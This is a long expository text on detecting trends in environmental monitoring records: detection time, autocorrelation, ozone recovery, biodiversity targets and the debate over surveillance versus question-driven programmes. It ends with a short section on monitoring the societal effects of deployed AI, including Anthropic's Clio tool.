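Because of noise, a straight line fitted to a few years of data nearly always slopes up or down, even when nothing is changing. The analyst may therefore report a trend that doesn't exist, which is a false alarm. Scientists usually accept a 5 per cent risk of this, or about one false alarm for every 20 records without a trend. The opposite mistake is to miss a real trend. *Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a real change of a given size, and *time to detection* is the length of record needed to distinguish a trend from noise with a stated power.

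Successive readings also tend to resemble each other, as when one warm month follows another. Statisticians call this *autocorrelation* and measure it with a number, *a*, which is 0 when the readings are independent and approaches 1 when each is nearly a copy of the last. Autocorrelation produces runs of high or low values that look like trends, and it reduces the information each new reading adds. When *a* is 0.5, 120 monthly readings provide about as much information about a trend as 40 independent ones, and an analyst who overlooks this and tests at the 5 per cent level will raise false alarms in about 25 per cent of records without a trend.

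### Calculating the time to detection

Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, explain how these quantities determine the time to detection. If monthly readings are independent, the typical error in the estimated yearly trend after *n* years is

error = noise / n^(3/2)

The error in an estimated trend shrinks quickly as the record gets longer, because a longer record has more readings and spreads them over more time. Doubling the length of the record cuts the error to a little over a third.

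The analyst announces a trend if the estimate is more than two errors away from zero, which keeps false alarms to about 5 per cent. A real trend of exactly two errors would pass this test only half the time, because the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. To pass nine times in ten, the real trend has to be about 1.3 errors larger, or 3.3 errors in total. Setting the trend equal to 3.3 errors, solving for *n* and allowing for autocorrelation gives

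years = [3.3 × (noise / yearly trend) × √((1 + a) / (1 − a))]^(2/3)

If the noise is 10 per cent of the mean and there is no autocorrelation, a trend of 1 per cent a year takes 33^(2/3), or about 10, years to detect. If the autocorrelation *a* is 0.5, it takes about 15 years. With the same noise and no autocorrelation, taking one reading a year instead of twelve multiplies the detection time by the cube root of 12, to about 24 years.

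| Noise | Yearly trend | Monthly readings, a = 0 | Monthly readings, a = 0.5 | One reading a year, a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 6 years | 9 years | 15 years |
| 10% | 1% | 10 years | 15 years | 24 years |
| 10% | 0.5% | 16 years | 23 years | 37 years |
| 10% | 0.1% | 48 years | 69 years | 109 years |

Halving the noise shortens the time needed to detect a trend by 37 per cent, and so does doubling the size of the trend. Station operators can't choose the trend, but they can often reduce the noise with better instruments or a better site. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that detecting a change of 5 per cent a decade in ground-level ozone would take about 12 years at Cape Grim, in Tasmania, and 56 in Samoa.

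These estimates are rough, especially before a programme starts. A few years of data are enough to measure the noise fairly well, but autocorrelation takes longer. For total ozone at Tateno, in Japan, the formula gives a detection time of about 14 years. If the planners had only two years of data to estimate the autocorrelation, the plausible range would be 9 to 20 years.

### Breaks in a record

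The formula also assumes that the measurement method stays the same. If someone replaces an instrument halfway through and nobody knows how much the new one's readings differ from the old one's, the analyst has to estimate that difference as well as the trend, which lengthens the time to detection by more than half.

Overlooking a jump in the readings can produce a false trend. Ultraviolet readings at Albuquerque, New Mexico, seemed to fall by 0.85 per cent a year between 1978 and 1990, about four times the estimated error in the trend. But they had dropped abruptly by about 9 per cent in 1986, for reasons that Weatherhead and colleagues could not establish. Once they allowed for the drop, the trend was a rise of 0.1 per cent a year, far too small to distinguish from zero.

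Running the old and new instruments side by side for a while avoids most of the problem, because it directly measures the jump between their readings. Shanklin did this at Halley with the two spectrophotometers.

### When nobody has said what to look for

The formula requires the size of the trend. Surveillance monitoring has no stated hypothesis, so the power to detect a hypothesised trend can't be calculated. A programme can still calculate the smallest steady trend that it could detect in each of its series. With ten years of independent monthly readings and 10 per cent noise, that is about 1 per cent a year. This figure is worth publishing, but it does not cover a change confined to one season or to something the programme doesn't measure.

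The best place to measure also depends on the expected change. Weatherhead and colleagues compared American stations that record ultraviolet light. If the trend were 5 per cent a decade at every station, detecting it would take 17 years in Tallahassee and 20 in Detroit. But past ozone losses suggested that ultraviolet light would increase more in the north, and at the expected rates detection would take 26 years in Detroit and 33 in Tallahassee. Without that expectation, planners would have chosen Tallahassee because its readings are less noisy. The British Antarctic Survey had preferred autumn ozone readings because they were also less noisy, but the ozone was disappearing in spring.

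Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example in *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*. They used climate models to estimate when scientists could first have detected ozone loss if modern satellites had been operating since 1950. Their estimate was 1957, in the tropical upper stratosphere, where natural variation is very small. The main cause at that time was carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent. The loss would not have been detectable by 1960 in total ozone, which stations such as Halley measured, because the natural variation in total ozone was at least twice as large as the loss. Nobody in 1950 had a reason to watch the tropical upper stratosphere in particular, since the theory that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone dates from 1974.

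Watching many things at once creates a different problem. If a programme tests 200 series at the 5 per cent level and none of them is really changing, it should still expect

200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms

False alarms may be unevenly spread across sets of records. Bird counts from neighbouring woods respond to the same weather, so one set might produce no false alarms and another might produce thirty.

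The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. The analyst then announces a trend only if it is about 3.7 errors from zero instead of 2. For 90 per cent power, the real trend must be about 5.0 errors instead of 3.3, so the time to detection grows by a factor of

(5.0 / 3.3)^(2/3) ≈ 1.3

The ten-year wait becomes more than thirteen years. The statistical penalty for adding more series grows slowly after that, and even with 20,000 series the wait would be only about 50% longer than for one. Each series still has to be long enough to show a trend by itself.

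### How long animal counts need to be

Animal populations vary a great deal, and biologists often count them only once a year. In *Minimum Time Required to Detect Population Trends*, White (2019) divided 822 complete records of vertebrate populations, each at least 35 years long, into every possible run of consecutive years. For each population, he looked for the shortest length at which at least 80 per cent of the runs showed a significant trend.

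Detecting a trend took 15.9 years on average. About 72 per cent of the populations needed at least 10 years of monitoring, and 31 per cent needed at least 20. Fish typically needed more than 20. Lifespan and other biological traits explained very little of the difference between populations, although White had expected long-lived species to need longer records.

Populations with more autocorrelation needed fewer years of monitoring, although the formula predicts the opposite. White seems to have measured autocorrelation in the raw counts, where a steady trend makes neighbouring years look alike. He also used ordinary regression, which can make slow natural swings look like trends, so some of his detection times may be too short. Of the 822 populations, 747 were birds, so the results are weak evidence about mammals or sharks.

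A short record can also be misleading. *Experimenting with the past to improve environmental monitoring programs* (White and Bahlai) describes a long farming experiment that compared ways of tilling the soil. Researchers needed ten years of data to see the true difference, and more than a third of the shorter runs gave statistically significant results that favoured the wrong method. Simpler questions can need less data. In an analysis of the North American Breeding Bird Survey, short or infrequent sampling was enough to tell whether a species was increasing or decreasing, but not by how much.

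### Testing whether declines have stopped by 2030

In 2022 governments adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which sets targets for 2030. To judge whether conservation is working, scientists have to detect a change in a trend, which is harder than detecting the trend itself.

Leung and Gonzalez (2024), in *Global monitoring for biodiversity*, studied 198 groups of animals, such as the birds of Ghana or the fish of Taiwan. They found 62 whose estimated average decline was more than 1.5 per cent a year, then simulated a policy that stopped each decline immediately. They could reliably detect the improvement in only 14 of the 62, even with thousands of populations sampled afterwards.

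More sampling after the policy doesn't solve this because the uncertainty comes from the earlier data. Let *b* be the trend before the policy and *f* the trend after it. If the errors are independent, then

error in (f − b) = √(error in f² + error in b²)

Scientists can make the error in a future trend as small as they like by counting more animals, but the error in comparing it with the baseline trend can never be smaller than the error in the baseline. Leung and Gonzalez suggest improving the estimates of current trends while there is still time, or comparing future trends with a fixed standard, such as a decline of 1.5 per cent a year. The second option avoids the poor baseline but does not measure improvement, because a group could meet the standard without having improved.

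England has a legal target to halt the decline in species abundance by 2030. Attwood, Gregory and colleagues (2026), in *Aiming Higher to Test a Bend in the Curve of Biodiversity Loss*, tested a method for assessing such a target by adding eight years of simulated data to real English records. The method estimates the probability that a combined index of many species is stable or rising.

The test worked well for 39 bird species but poorly for 39 species of butterflies and moths, whose numbers fluctuate more. When the simulated butterflies and moths were increasing by 1 per cent a year, 19 of 50 runs wrongly gave a probability of 5 per cent or less that the decline had stopped. Even with 1,132 species of many kinds, the test usually failed to detect an increase of 0.1 per cent a year. A country might therefore have to exceed the target by a wide margin before anyone could confirm that it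 had met it.

Later data can also reverse a conclusion about a trend. In one example, bird numbers were rising, but an assessment for 2020 showed a continuing decline until the analysts included data from 2023. England must report on its target by April 2032, when it will probably have data only up to 2030. Attwood and colleagues sensibly recommend treating such a result as provisional. Many countries may have to do the same, because most indicators for the global targets cannot detect change by 2030 in their current form, according to Pollock and colleagues.

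### The slow recovery of Antarctic ozone

Ozone over Antarctica should be recovering now that governments have restricted CFCs, but these gases leave the atmosphere slowly, so the expected rise is small. *Analysis of Antarctic ozone trends from 1979 to 2023* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that before 2000 total ozone fell by about 6 Dobson units a year in September and October. From 2001 to 2019 it rose in September by 1.5 units a year. If the noise is the same, a trend one-quarter as large takes about 2.5 times as long to detect.

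The noise has also changed. When a natural shift in the winds leaves the polar stratosphere unusually cold, chlorine destroys more ozone, which amplifies the natural swings in ozone. In the model used in *Fingerprinting the Recovery of Antarctic Ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025), this amplification more than doubled the noise in spring ozone trends in the lower stratosphere.

To get around this, they looked for a pattern instead of a single rising line. Models predict how much ozone should increase in each month and at each height as CFCs decline. Wang and colleagues called this pattern a fingerprint and compared it with satellite measurements taken since 2005. They then calculated

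signal-to-noise ratio = match between the observed trends and the fingerprint / typical match between random natural trends and the fingerprint

Natural variation might raise ozone at one height in one month, but it is much less likely to reproduce the whole pattern across heights and months. For 2005–2018, the match to that pattern was significant at the 5 per cent level, and falling concentrations of CFCs and similar gases explained more of it than rising greenhouse gases did.

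MIT News quoted Susan Solomon as saying that "with 95 percent confidence, it is recovering", but that figure applies to the period ending in 2018. Ozone was unusually low from 2020 onwards, partly because of Australian wildfires and the eruption of the Hunga volcano, and with data up to 2023 the match was significant only at the 10 per cent level. In October and November, the recovery could not yet be distinguished from the noise. Wang and colleagues had reason to stop at 2018, since their models did not include these events, but ending the record just before several years of low ozone makes the result look stronger.

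Simple trends are even more sensitive to the final years. He and colleagues found that extending the September record from 2019 to 2023 reduced the rise from 1.5 units a year to almost nothing. An earlier paper, *The signs of Antarctic ozone hole recovery*, had reported an increase inside the polar vortex for 2001–2013 that was significant at the 99.9 per cent level. That significance level accounts only for the kinds of variation included in the analyst's model, and no model included the fires of 2020. The fingerprint is better evidence because it also tests whether ozone is rising where theory predicts.

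### Sudden changes

All these calculations concern gradual trends. In a briefing on water quality, the US Geological Survey (USGS) puts the choice between a step and a steady trend first among the issues in selecting a test.

A step can be much easier to detect. Suppose that the mean suddenly falls by 10 per cent at a known date, the noise is also 10 per cent, and the monthly readings are independent. If there is a long record from before the fall, the number of months needed afterwards is

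months = (3.3 × noise / size of step)² ≈ 11

Without that baseline, the analyst would need about 22 months on each side. The same loss spread over ten years at 1 per cent a year would take the full ten years to detect.

If nobody knows the date of the step, the analyst has to test many possible dates, which again raises the risk of false alarms. *Changepoint* tests account for this search, but Pollock and colleagues warn that the tests need checking on ecological data with autocorrelation and uneven sampling. Brief events are even harder to detect, because a pulse of pollution that passes between two monthly visits may leave no trace, however many years the record covers.

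### Acting before the result is significant

The 5 per cent significance level is a convention for limiting false alarms, and it is set without regard to the harm a delay would do. If a population is falling by 5 per cent a year and biologists need 16 years to detect the decline, more than half the animals will be gone by then (0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44). White accepts that precaution may be more appropriate when waiting for a trend would leave too little time to act.

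A simple rule compares the two possible mistakes. If action costs C and would prevent a loss L, and the probability that the decline is real is *p*, then acting is worthwhile on average when

p > C / L

If protecting a species would do a tenth as much harm as losing it, a 10 per cent probability is enough to justify protection. *L* is large because extinction is irreversible, while an unnecessary temporary fishing restriction may do little harm. A significance level can't be used as *p*, because analysts calculate it by assuming that there is no decline.

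Leung and Gonzalez estimated such probabilities directly. Of their 198 groups, 11 were declining with 95 per cent certainty, but 37 had at least a 70 per cent chance of a decline faster than 1.5 per cent a year, and 148 had at least a 10 per cent chance. Waiting for 95 per cent certainty would leave out many groups that are probably declining. Acting at a 10 per cent threshold would mean intervening for three-quarters of all the groups, which few governments could afford. Leung and Gonzalez leave the choice of threshold to society.

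The best first response to many alarms is an inexpensive check against independent data. Retesting ten false alarms at the 5 per cent level should leave an average of 0.5 false alarms. A check that needed a new series of measurements could take another decade, but another station's records or stored samples might provide the answer within months.

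## Should monitoring start from a question?

A record that takes ten or twenty years to show a trend needs funding throughout, so its funders have to decide early what to measure and why. Ecologists have argued about this for more than twenty years. Some want every programme to start from hypotheses about how a population or ecosystem works. Others want to reserve some money for broad records that aren't tied to a single question.

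### The case against surveillance

The best-known critique of surveillance monitoring is *Monitoring for conservation* (2006), by Nichols and Williams of the US Geological Survey. In their view, a programme counts as surveillance if it lacks hypotheses, whatever its size. A survey of fifty species across a continent is targeted if its designers meant it to choose between explanations. Nichols and Williams accept that surveillance produces useful information and don't propose closing existing programmes, but they argue that conservationists could learn more by spending the same money differently.

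The case for starting from a question draws on a 1964 paper by John Platt, who argued that science advances fastest when researchers set up competing hypotheses and then collect data that will rule some of them out. A falling population count rules out very little, because many hypotheses can explain almost any series of counts. A long record is therefore useful for suggesting hypotheses in hindsight but poor for testing them. The dispute over the Krefeld insects is an example.

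In a typical surveillance programme, no one acts or looks for the cause of a decline until it is statistically significant. Nichols and Williams think a significance test is the wrong trigger. The test assumes that there is no decline until the data are strong enough to reject that assumption, and even then it does not show what to do. The right action depends on how many animals are left and what each possible measure would achieve. A decline of 3 per cent a year might require emergency measures in a population of 200 and none in one of two million, yet the test could give the same result for both.

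Waiting for statistical significance also causes a delay, often of more than a decade, during which a small population can come much closer to extinction.

A monitoring programme that starts without a question also needs a second study of causes and remedies once it finds a decline, and together the two can easily cost more than one study that tests remedies from the start. Conservationists already know of more problems than they can afford to solve, so it is hard to justify searching for new ones. Nichols and Williams add that managers need to know how to remedy a decline more than they need to know its cause.

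The collapse of India's vultures supports the point about cost, because vulture counts could not show that diclofenac was the cause, and it took a separate investigation to find out. But the case fits the point about remedies poorly, because nobody would have thought of testing a ban on a cattle painkiller until someone found the drug in vultures' kidneys.

Nichols and Williams concede that surveillance revealed unexpected declines of farmland birds in Britain. They reply that neither surveillance nor targeted monitoring can reliably catch the unforeseen, and that targeted programmes catch some of it too. Their example is a North American survey, used to help set hunting rules, that clearly showed an unexpected decline of pintail ducks in the late 1970s and 1980s. This reply is the weakest part of their case, because two unreliable methods can still differ a great deal in how often they succeed,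 and one example doesn't show which finds more.

### Setting the rules for duck hunting

The survey that revealed the pintail decline is also part of Nichols and Williams's main example of targeted monitoring. Since 1995 American officials have used the survey to set the hunting rules for mallards. They aim to maximize the long-term harvest, but they give the harvest less value when they predict fewer than 8.8 million breeding mallards. Each year they choose one of four packages of season lengths and daily limits.

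The best choice depends on whether hunting adds to natural deaths or mostly kills ducks that would have died anyway, and on whether crowding reduces breeding strongly or only weakly. Biologists did not know the answer to either question. Combining the possibilities gives four models of the population, and in 1995 biologists trusted them all equally, giving each a weight of 0.25.

Every spring, survey crews in aircraft estimate the numbers of ducks and ponds over about 3.6 million square kilometres of Canada and the United States. Biologists compare the result with what each model predicted a year earlier and adjust the weights:

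new weight = (old weight × fit) / (sum of old weight × fit for all four models)

Here "fit" measures how probable the survey result would be if that model were correct. Suppose the models predicted 8.0, 8.4, 8.8 and 9.2 million mallards, and the survey found 8.4 million, with a typical error of 0.4 million. After one year the weights would be about 0.26, 0.43, 0.26 and 0.06. Officials then work out which package of rules does best across all four models, counting each in proportion to its weight. They don't have to wait for a significant result, because even a small shift in the weights can affect the next season's rules.

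The method suits mallards because officials control hunting, whose effects are among the things they are uncertain about, and can learn from changing it. It is less suited to a hazard that none of the models includes. The weights always add up to 1, so a bad model can gain weight merely because the others are worse. To notice something unforeseen, someone has to check how far off all the predictions were. Nichols and Williams do expect biologists to revise their models when none predicts well.

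### Passive, mandated and question-driven programmes

*The science and application of ecological monitoring* (Lindenmayer and Likens, 2010) divides long-term monitoring into three kinds. Likens helped start the Hubbard Brook study, and Lindenmayer has led long-term research in Australian forests.

*Passive monitoring* has no stated question or study design and little purpose beyond curiosity. *Mandated monitoring* is what a law or government requires, such as records of weather and river flow. It can show whether conditions are getting better or worse over a large area, but not why. *Question-driven monitoring* starts from a model of how an ecosystem works and uses it to make predictions that researchers can test, often by comparing places under different management. It is better at explaining changes, but the explanation may not apply to other regions.

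Lindenmayer and Likens favour adaptive monitoring, a form of question-driven monitoring. Researchers sketch how they think the ecosystem works, derive questions from the sketch, and design the sampling with a statistician. They analyse the data often, which reveals errors as well as results, and then revise the questions. They can add new measurements, but before replacing an old method they have to test how the change would affect the long-term record.

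Lindenmayer and Likens think monitoring in general has a poor record. Of more than 55 programmes on New Zealand's tussock grasslands, nearly half never reported results. Some programmes measure a long list of things badly because their planners could not agree on what mattered. Other planners look for a species that can represent the whole ecosystem. Specialists have proposed over 55 major groups of organisms for this role, from viruses to mammals, usually without explaining what the group would indicate.

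An unreported programme is a waste of money, but the New Zealand figure doesn't show that programmes failed because they lacked a question. Showing that would require a comparison with the failure rate of question-driven programmes in similar grasslands. Lindenmayer and Likens list other reasons for failure, including lost funding and the departure of key staff, which could end a programme with or without a question.

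### Surprises from studies that had a question

There is less need for surveillance if question-driven studies also produce unexpected findings. In *Improved probability of detection of ecological "surprises"* (2010), Lindenmayer, Likens and colleagues describe findings from four studies they lead, each more than 25 years old. They define a surprise as a result that researchers had not considered, even as an unlikely possibility. One of their examples is the acid rain at Hubbard Brook.

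In the Yukon, researchers studying snowshoe hares found that squirrels, which biologists usually think of as plant-eaters, were killing many newborn hares. Predators caused 82 per cent of the losses in the hares' first two weeks, and squirrels accounted for at least 58 per cent of those killings. In the same forest, giving hares extra food while keeping out mammal predators raised their density tenfold, far more than either measure did alone. In Australia, an individual tree-dwelling marsupial might use up to 20 hollow trees in 18 months, although biologists had believed each animal kept to one or a few. In California, early results suggested that gophers disturbed a grassland more or less everywhere, but longer study showed that the disturbance varied greatly between years and places.

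Based on these studies, Lindenmayer and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to find more surprises run different kinds of research in the same place, keep specimens, spend time in the field, and start work immediately after a fire or storm. They also suggest that surprises become more frequent after seven to ten years of work. Their graph of this pattern uses hypothetical curves based on their own experience, not on a count of surprises.

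The four studies show that research with a question can produce surprises, but not that it produces more of them than surveillance does, because the researchers chose their own successful programmes without comparing them with others. Most of the surprises concern how ecosystems work. Only the detection of acid rain led to the control of a pollutant, and it did not depend on a long record. Although they criticise passive monitoring, Lindenmayer and colleagues want some ecological research to remain driven by curiosity.

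### The defence of broad records

Lindenmayer and Likens had named two programmes, the Alberta Biodiversity Monitoring Institute in Canada and PPBio in Brazil and Australia, as examples of collecting data first and thinking of questions later. Haughland, Hero and colleagues, scientists from both programmes, replied in a 2010 letter, *Planning forwards*. They said their programmes do have a question, which is how biodiversity changes as human activities change. The question is broad because logging, roads, farming and climate all act on a region at once, and a small study of one of them can't show their combined effect.

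Haughland and colleagues also defend the programmes' design, which uses the same methods at systematically placed sites and records many groups of organisms. The sites include both heavily used and nearly untouched land, so researchers can compare the two even as land use changes. The programmes are meant to outlast the careers of the scientists who run them, whereas many well-known long-term studies depend on a few committed people.

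In a reply printed with the letter, Lindenmayer and Likens still called both programmes passive. Alberta's sites are evenly spaced, although vegetation, logging, fire and insect attack may matter more to the organisms than location. They argued that without deliberate differences in treatment, researchers would struggle to separate the effects of several pressures acting together. PPBio in Australia used about 30 plots one kilometre apart, a spacing that may suit some organisms but be useless for others.

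The two sides are mostly talking about different steps. A regular grid is a reasonable way to detect an unpredicted change, because nobody knows in advance where to look, but it is a poor way to attribute the change to a cause, for the reasons Lindenmayer and Likens give.

Broad monitoring can also be selective. Nobody knows which questions will matter in fifty years, but rainfall, plant growth and the phosphorus in a lake affect or reflect so much else that measuring them will probably remain useful. Cheap measurements are also more likely to survive a budget cut. Letting other people use the data helps too. Before 1995, fewer than 500 people a year received data from the main American network for monitoring the chemistry of rain. Once the network put its data online, people downloaded them more than 18,000 times a year.

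### Devils, bats and grassland birds

Wintle, Runge and Bekessy (2010) offer a more thorough defence in *Allocating monitoring effort in the face of unknown unknowns*, beginning with cases in which surveillance records proved useful.

| Case | Why the record existed | What people already knew | What the record added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasmanian devils | Night counts by spotlight since 1975, to watch threatened species and help regulate hunting | A facial tumour disease was affecting devils | A link between the disease and falling numbers |
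| Bats in the eastern United States | Counts of officially threatened bats, with other species counted alongside | Property owners had reported the problem | The extent and speed of the decline |
| Grassland birds in the United States | The Breeding Bird Survey, a general count of many species | Observers suspected declines | Confirmation of steep declines across the country |

In all three cases, people already suspected a problem and the monitoring record confirmed it. Having an existing record can still save years. The devils' disease spread so quickly that researchers starting a new study would have struggled to find uninfected populations, but they could compare existing counts from before and after it appeared. White-nose syndrome, the disease killing the bats, also spread before anyone could have established a new baseline.

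The records' effect on the response is less certain. Wintle and colleagues think that without the records, action on the devils and bats might have come later, and there might not have been enough political will to help the grassland birds. This is plausible, but for the devils and bats they rely partly on personal communications from people involved, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

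Their fourth case is scientific. In 1979, researchers began mapping and measuring about 20,000 trees on Barro Colorado Island, in Panama, to understand the dynamics of tropical forest. More than twenty years later, the ecologist Stephen Hubbell used the data to support a new theory of biodiversity that nobody could have had in mind when the project began.

### A model of what surveillance is worth

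Wintle and colleagues then ask how a manager should divide a fixed budget between targeted monitoring and surveillance. Their model gives the expected net benefit as

V = R × [1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)] − f × C × (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

*R* is the gain from managing a known problem better. The targeted programme has a chance *q*₁ of achieving it, and surveillance has a chance *q*₂. *C* is the cost of an unforeseen disaster, and *f* is the chance that one is on its way. If one is, the targeted programme detects it with probability *p*₁ and surveillance with probability *p*₂. Each programme's *p* and *q* depend on its funding. The first part of the formula is the expected gain from at least one programme succeeding, and the second is the expected loss from both missing the disaster.

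If the whole budget has to go to one programme, surveillance is the better choice when

p₂ − p₁ > (R / fC) × (q₁ − q₂)

Wintle and colleagues conclude that surveillance can be a rational investment if it is more likely than targeted monitoring to discover or confirm something unforeseen, and if such a discovery would be worth substantially more than the management improvements from targeted monitoring. They add that these conditions are not easy to meet, and they could not find a programme whose founders had set out this reasoning before investing.

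Suppose an agency could gain $2 million by managing a known problem better and could lose $100 million to an unforeseen problem. Targeted monitoring would have an 80 per cent chance of securing the gain and a 10 per cent chance of catching the unforeseen problem, while surveillance would have chances of 30 and 40 per cent. The table shows the expected result of each in millions of dollars.

| Chance of an unforeseen disaster | All targeted | All surveillance | Better choice |
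|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 | 0.0 | Targeted |
| 2% | −0.2 | −0.6 | Targeted |
| 5% | −2.9 | −2.4 | Surveillance |
| 10% | −7.4 | −5.4 | Surveillance |

The better choice changes when *f* passes about 3.3 per cent. Wintle and colleagues hope to estimate *f* to within an order of magnitude, which for this agency could mean between 1 and 10 per cent. Because that range includes 3.3 per cent, the agency could not use such an estimate to decide which choice is better.

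The model also assumes that detecting a disaster is enough to avert it. That is hard to accept given the histories of PCBs, tributyltin and diclofenac. If people identify the cause and act in time in only a fraction *a* of cases, the left side of the condition becomes *a*(p₂ − p₁). If *a* is one-half, the agency should choose targeted monitoring even when the chance of disaster is 5 per cent.

A manager can split a budget between targeted monitoring and surveillance. Wintle and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary threatened insect that lives in about 200 colonies. Good management could add 10 colonies, while an unforeseen disaster, with a probability of 1 per cent, would destroy 100. With $100,000 to spend, targeted monitoring alone gives an expected gain of 7.0 colonies and surveillance alone gives 2.05, but the best plan puts about 57 per cent of the money into targeted monitoring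 and the rest into surveillance. With less than about $70,000, the best plan is to spend it all on targeted monitoring.

This result gives little support to watching for surprises, because surprises contribute almost nothing to it. The expected loss from the disaster is only one colony (0.01 × 100), and surveillance has at most about a 5 per cent chance of detecting it, so detecting it is worth at most 0.05 of a colony. Surveillance is worth funding mainly because it gives managers another chance to solve the known problem. Targeted monitoring succeeds at most 80 per cent of the time, however much they spend on it. If surveillance independently succeeds 30 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.2 × 0.7), or 86 per cent, which is worth an extra 0.6 of a colony.

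### Can anyone estimate the chance of a surprise?

Wintle and colleagues admit that *p*, the probability of detecting an unforeseen threat, is the hardest number to estimate. They suggest using history. For human diseases, an analyst could count new outbreaks over twenty years, measure how long each went unnoticed, and compare those delays with government spending on surveillance at the time. To estimate *f*, an agency could count how often it has had to pay for unbudgeted emergency measures.

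In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich rejects the whole approach. He argues that a threat isn't an unknown unknown if someone can reliably estimate its probability, its cost and the chance of detecting it, and he compares the method to catching a red koala by catching any koala and painting it red.

The objection is too sweeping for *f*, because a health ministry can estimate how many new diseases will appear in the next decade without knowing what any of them will be. It is stronger for *C*, because the average cost of past surprises may depend on one or two enormous ones, and the next may be worse than any so far. As for *p*, the historical record contains only the surprises that somebody eventually noticed, which makes every kind of monitoring look better at detection than it is.

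Wintle and colleagues also offer the model as a checklist, which requires no estimates. To use it, supporters of a survey must explain why they expect it to find more surprises than a targeted programme would. People who survey bats in caves, for example, have already decided which animals matter and what sort of surprise would be relevant. Wintle and colleagues recommend stating such aims openly, then checking whether the design could detect a decline early enough to be useful.

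### A fixed core with bursts of extra sampling

Some designs try to avoid the choice. Nichols and Williams suggested a modest version in 2006, in which researchers concentrate on the places that best distinguish between their hypotheses but also sample some other places lightly as surveillance. In 2026, Pollock and colleagues proposed a more ambitious version, Routine-Opportunistic Adaptive Monitoring, which adds bursts of sampling to a fixed routine.

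In one hypothetical example, instruments along a stream measure nitrate and dissolved oxygen every hour, and a program predicts the normal daily rise and fall of oxygen. If the readings differ from the prediction by more than about 2.5 standard deviations three times in a row, and other sensors also show a disturbance, the instruments there and at nearby stations begin to measure every 15 minutes. The system can also collect water for more expensive tests, such as DNA analysis. It returns to normal once the readings have stayed close to the prediction for 12 hours, or once it has located the source and finished sampling.

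Requiring three readings in a row guards against false alarms, but less well than it seems to. If the errors in hourly readings were independent and followed a normal distribution, chance would trigger a burst about once in 60 years. But errors in a stream's oxygen readings tend to persist from one hour to the next, so false alarms would be much more common, which is why the second kind of sensor matters.

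Extra sampling can also distort the long record, as Pollock and colleagues warn. Suppose nitrate is normally 1 milligram per litre but rises to 5 for six hours. The true average for the day is 2. If the instrument takes 18 hourly readings at the normal level and 24 quarter-hourly readings during the rise, the plain average of all 42 is about 3.3. A station that began sampling this way would seem to show worsening pollution over several years. Analysts can avoid this by marking the extra readings and giving each one less weight, but combining different kinds of data is harder. For instance, a conspicuous species might keep triggering extra surveys and come to dominate the record.

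The design is best suited to sudden events. A slow decline may never trigger a burst, particularly if the program keeps updating its baseline, so detecting it still depends on the routine measurements. Someone has to choose those measurements in advance, so the original dispute remains. Pollock and colleagues consider surveillance especially valuable for finding unexpected changes and credit it with revealing declines in North American birds and in insects. However, one of the insect studies they cite, Lister and Garcia's from Puerto Rico, is disputed.

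### What would settle the dispute

The positions are closer than the tone of the debate suggests. Haughland and colleagues say they do have a question, and their critics want to allow some monitoring driven by curiosity. Nichols and Williams accept baseline surveillance in places that ecologists have hardly studied, but they note that theory can sometimes replace it. For example, researchers in India predicted from basic ecology that tigers would be most numerous where their prey was most numerous, and confirmed this with a survey designed to test the prediction. The result gave conservationists a reason to protect the prey.

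The sides still disagree about how specific a question has to be, and about whether to spend money looking for unknown problems while known ones remain unsolved. The second disagreement is partly about values, so data won't resolve it. Whether surveillance finds more unforeseen hazards than targeted monitoring for the same money is a factual question, but none of these writers has the data to answer it.

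To calculate the number of discoveries per million dollars, someone would have to compile a list of programmes, choosing them by when they started rather than by what they found, so that unsuccessful ones are included. For each programme, the list would need the total cost, any unforeseen hazards it revealed, whether it first raised the suspicion of a hazard or only confirmed it, and how long people took to act.

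The list would have to be long because important discoveries are so rare. Suppose that both kinds of programme cost the same, but surveillance leads to discoveries twice as often. Two-thirds of all discoveries would then come from surveillance, rather than the half expected if both kinds were equally productive. Researchers would need nearly 70 discoveries to distinguish two-thirds from half with 80 per cent power. If a surveillance programme leads to one discovery every 100 years on average and a targeted programme to one every 200, they would need about 4,500 years of records from each kind, or about 150 programmes of each running for 30 years.

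A cheaper test would use known hazards. Analysts could take a broad record such as the Breeding Bird Survey, hide the data after a certain year, and see which of the declines that scientists later confirmed were already visible. They could then repeat the exercise using only the species and places that a targeted programme of the same cost would have covered. The difference in success rate would estimate *p*₂ − *p*₁, but only for the kinds of hazard that somebody eventually found.

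## Watching the effects of deployed AI on society

Companies test a new AI model before they release it, but as in a drug trial, someone has to choose beforehand what to measure. Testers can check whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison, but not how it will affect hiring, friendship or scientific writing once hundreds of millions of people use it every week. Several writers on AI policy therefore want companies and governments to keep monitoring AI's effects after release, partly to catch harms that nobody has anticipated.

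In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) argue that tests of a model's abilities cannot really assess harm to society as a whole, and that nobody can foresee some of the ways AI systems will interact. They take their examples from drug regulation, transport accident investigation, and the European Union's rules for online platforms. They do not compare monitoring AI to using ozone stations, specimen banks or snails, and parts of that comparison fail.

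Monitoring an AI system is different from monitoring its effects on society. A hospital monitors the system when it checks whether its chatbot has started to recommend wrong doses. Finding out whether patients have stopped going to the doctor because they ask a chatbot instead is monitoring society. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a paper from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, covers the first kind and deliberately leaves out social indicators and economic trends. The second kind is closer to finding PCBs in pike, and it is harder because a company's servers store what the chatbot wrote but not what the reader did next.

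### Sorting millions of conversations

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to learn what people were using its Claude models for without having staff read their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool works. An AI model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries whose numbers are similar. A model writes a title and description for each group, and another check removes any group whose description could identify someone. Analysts can then browse the remaining groups on a map.

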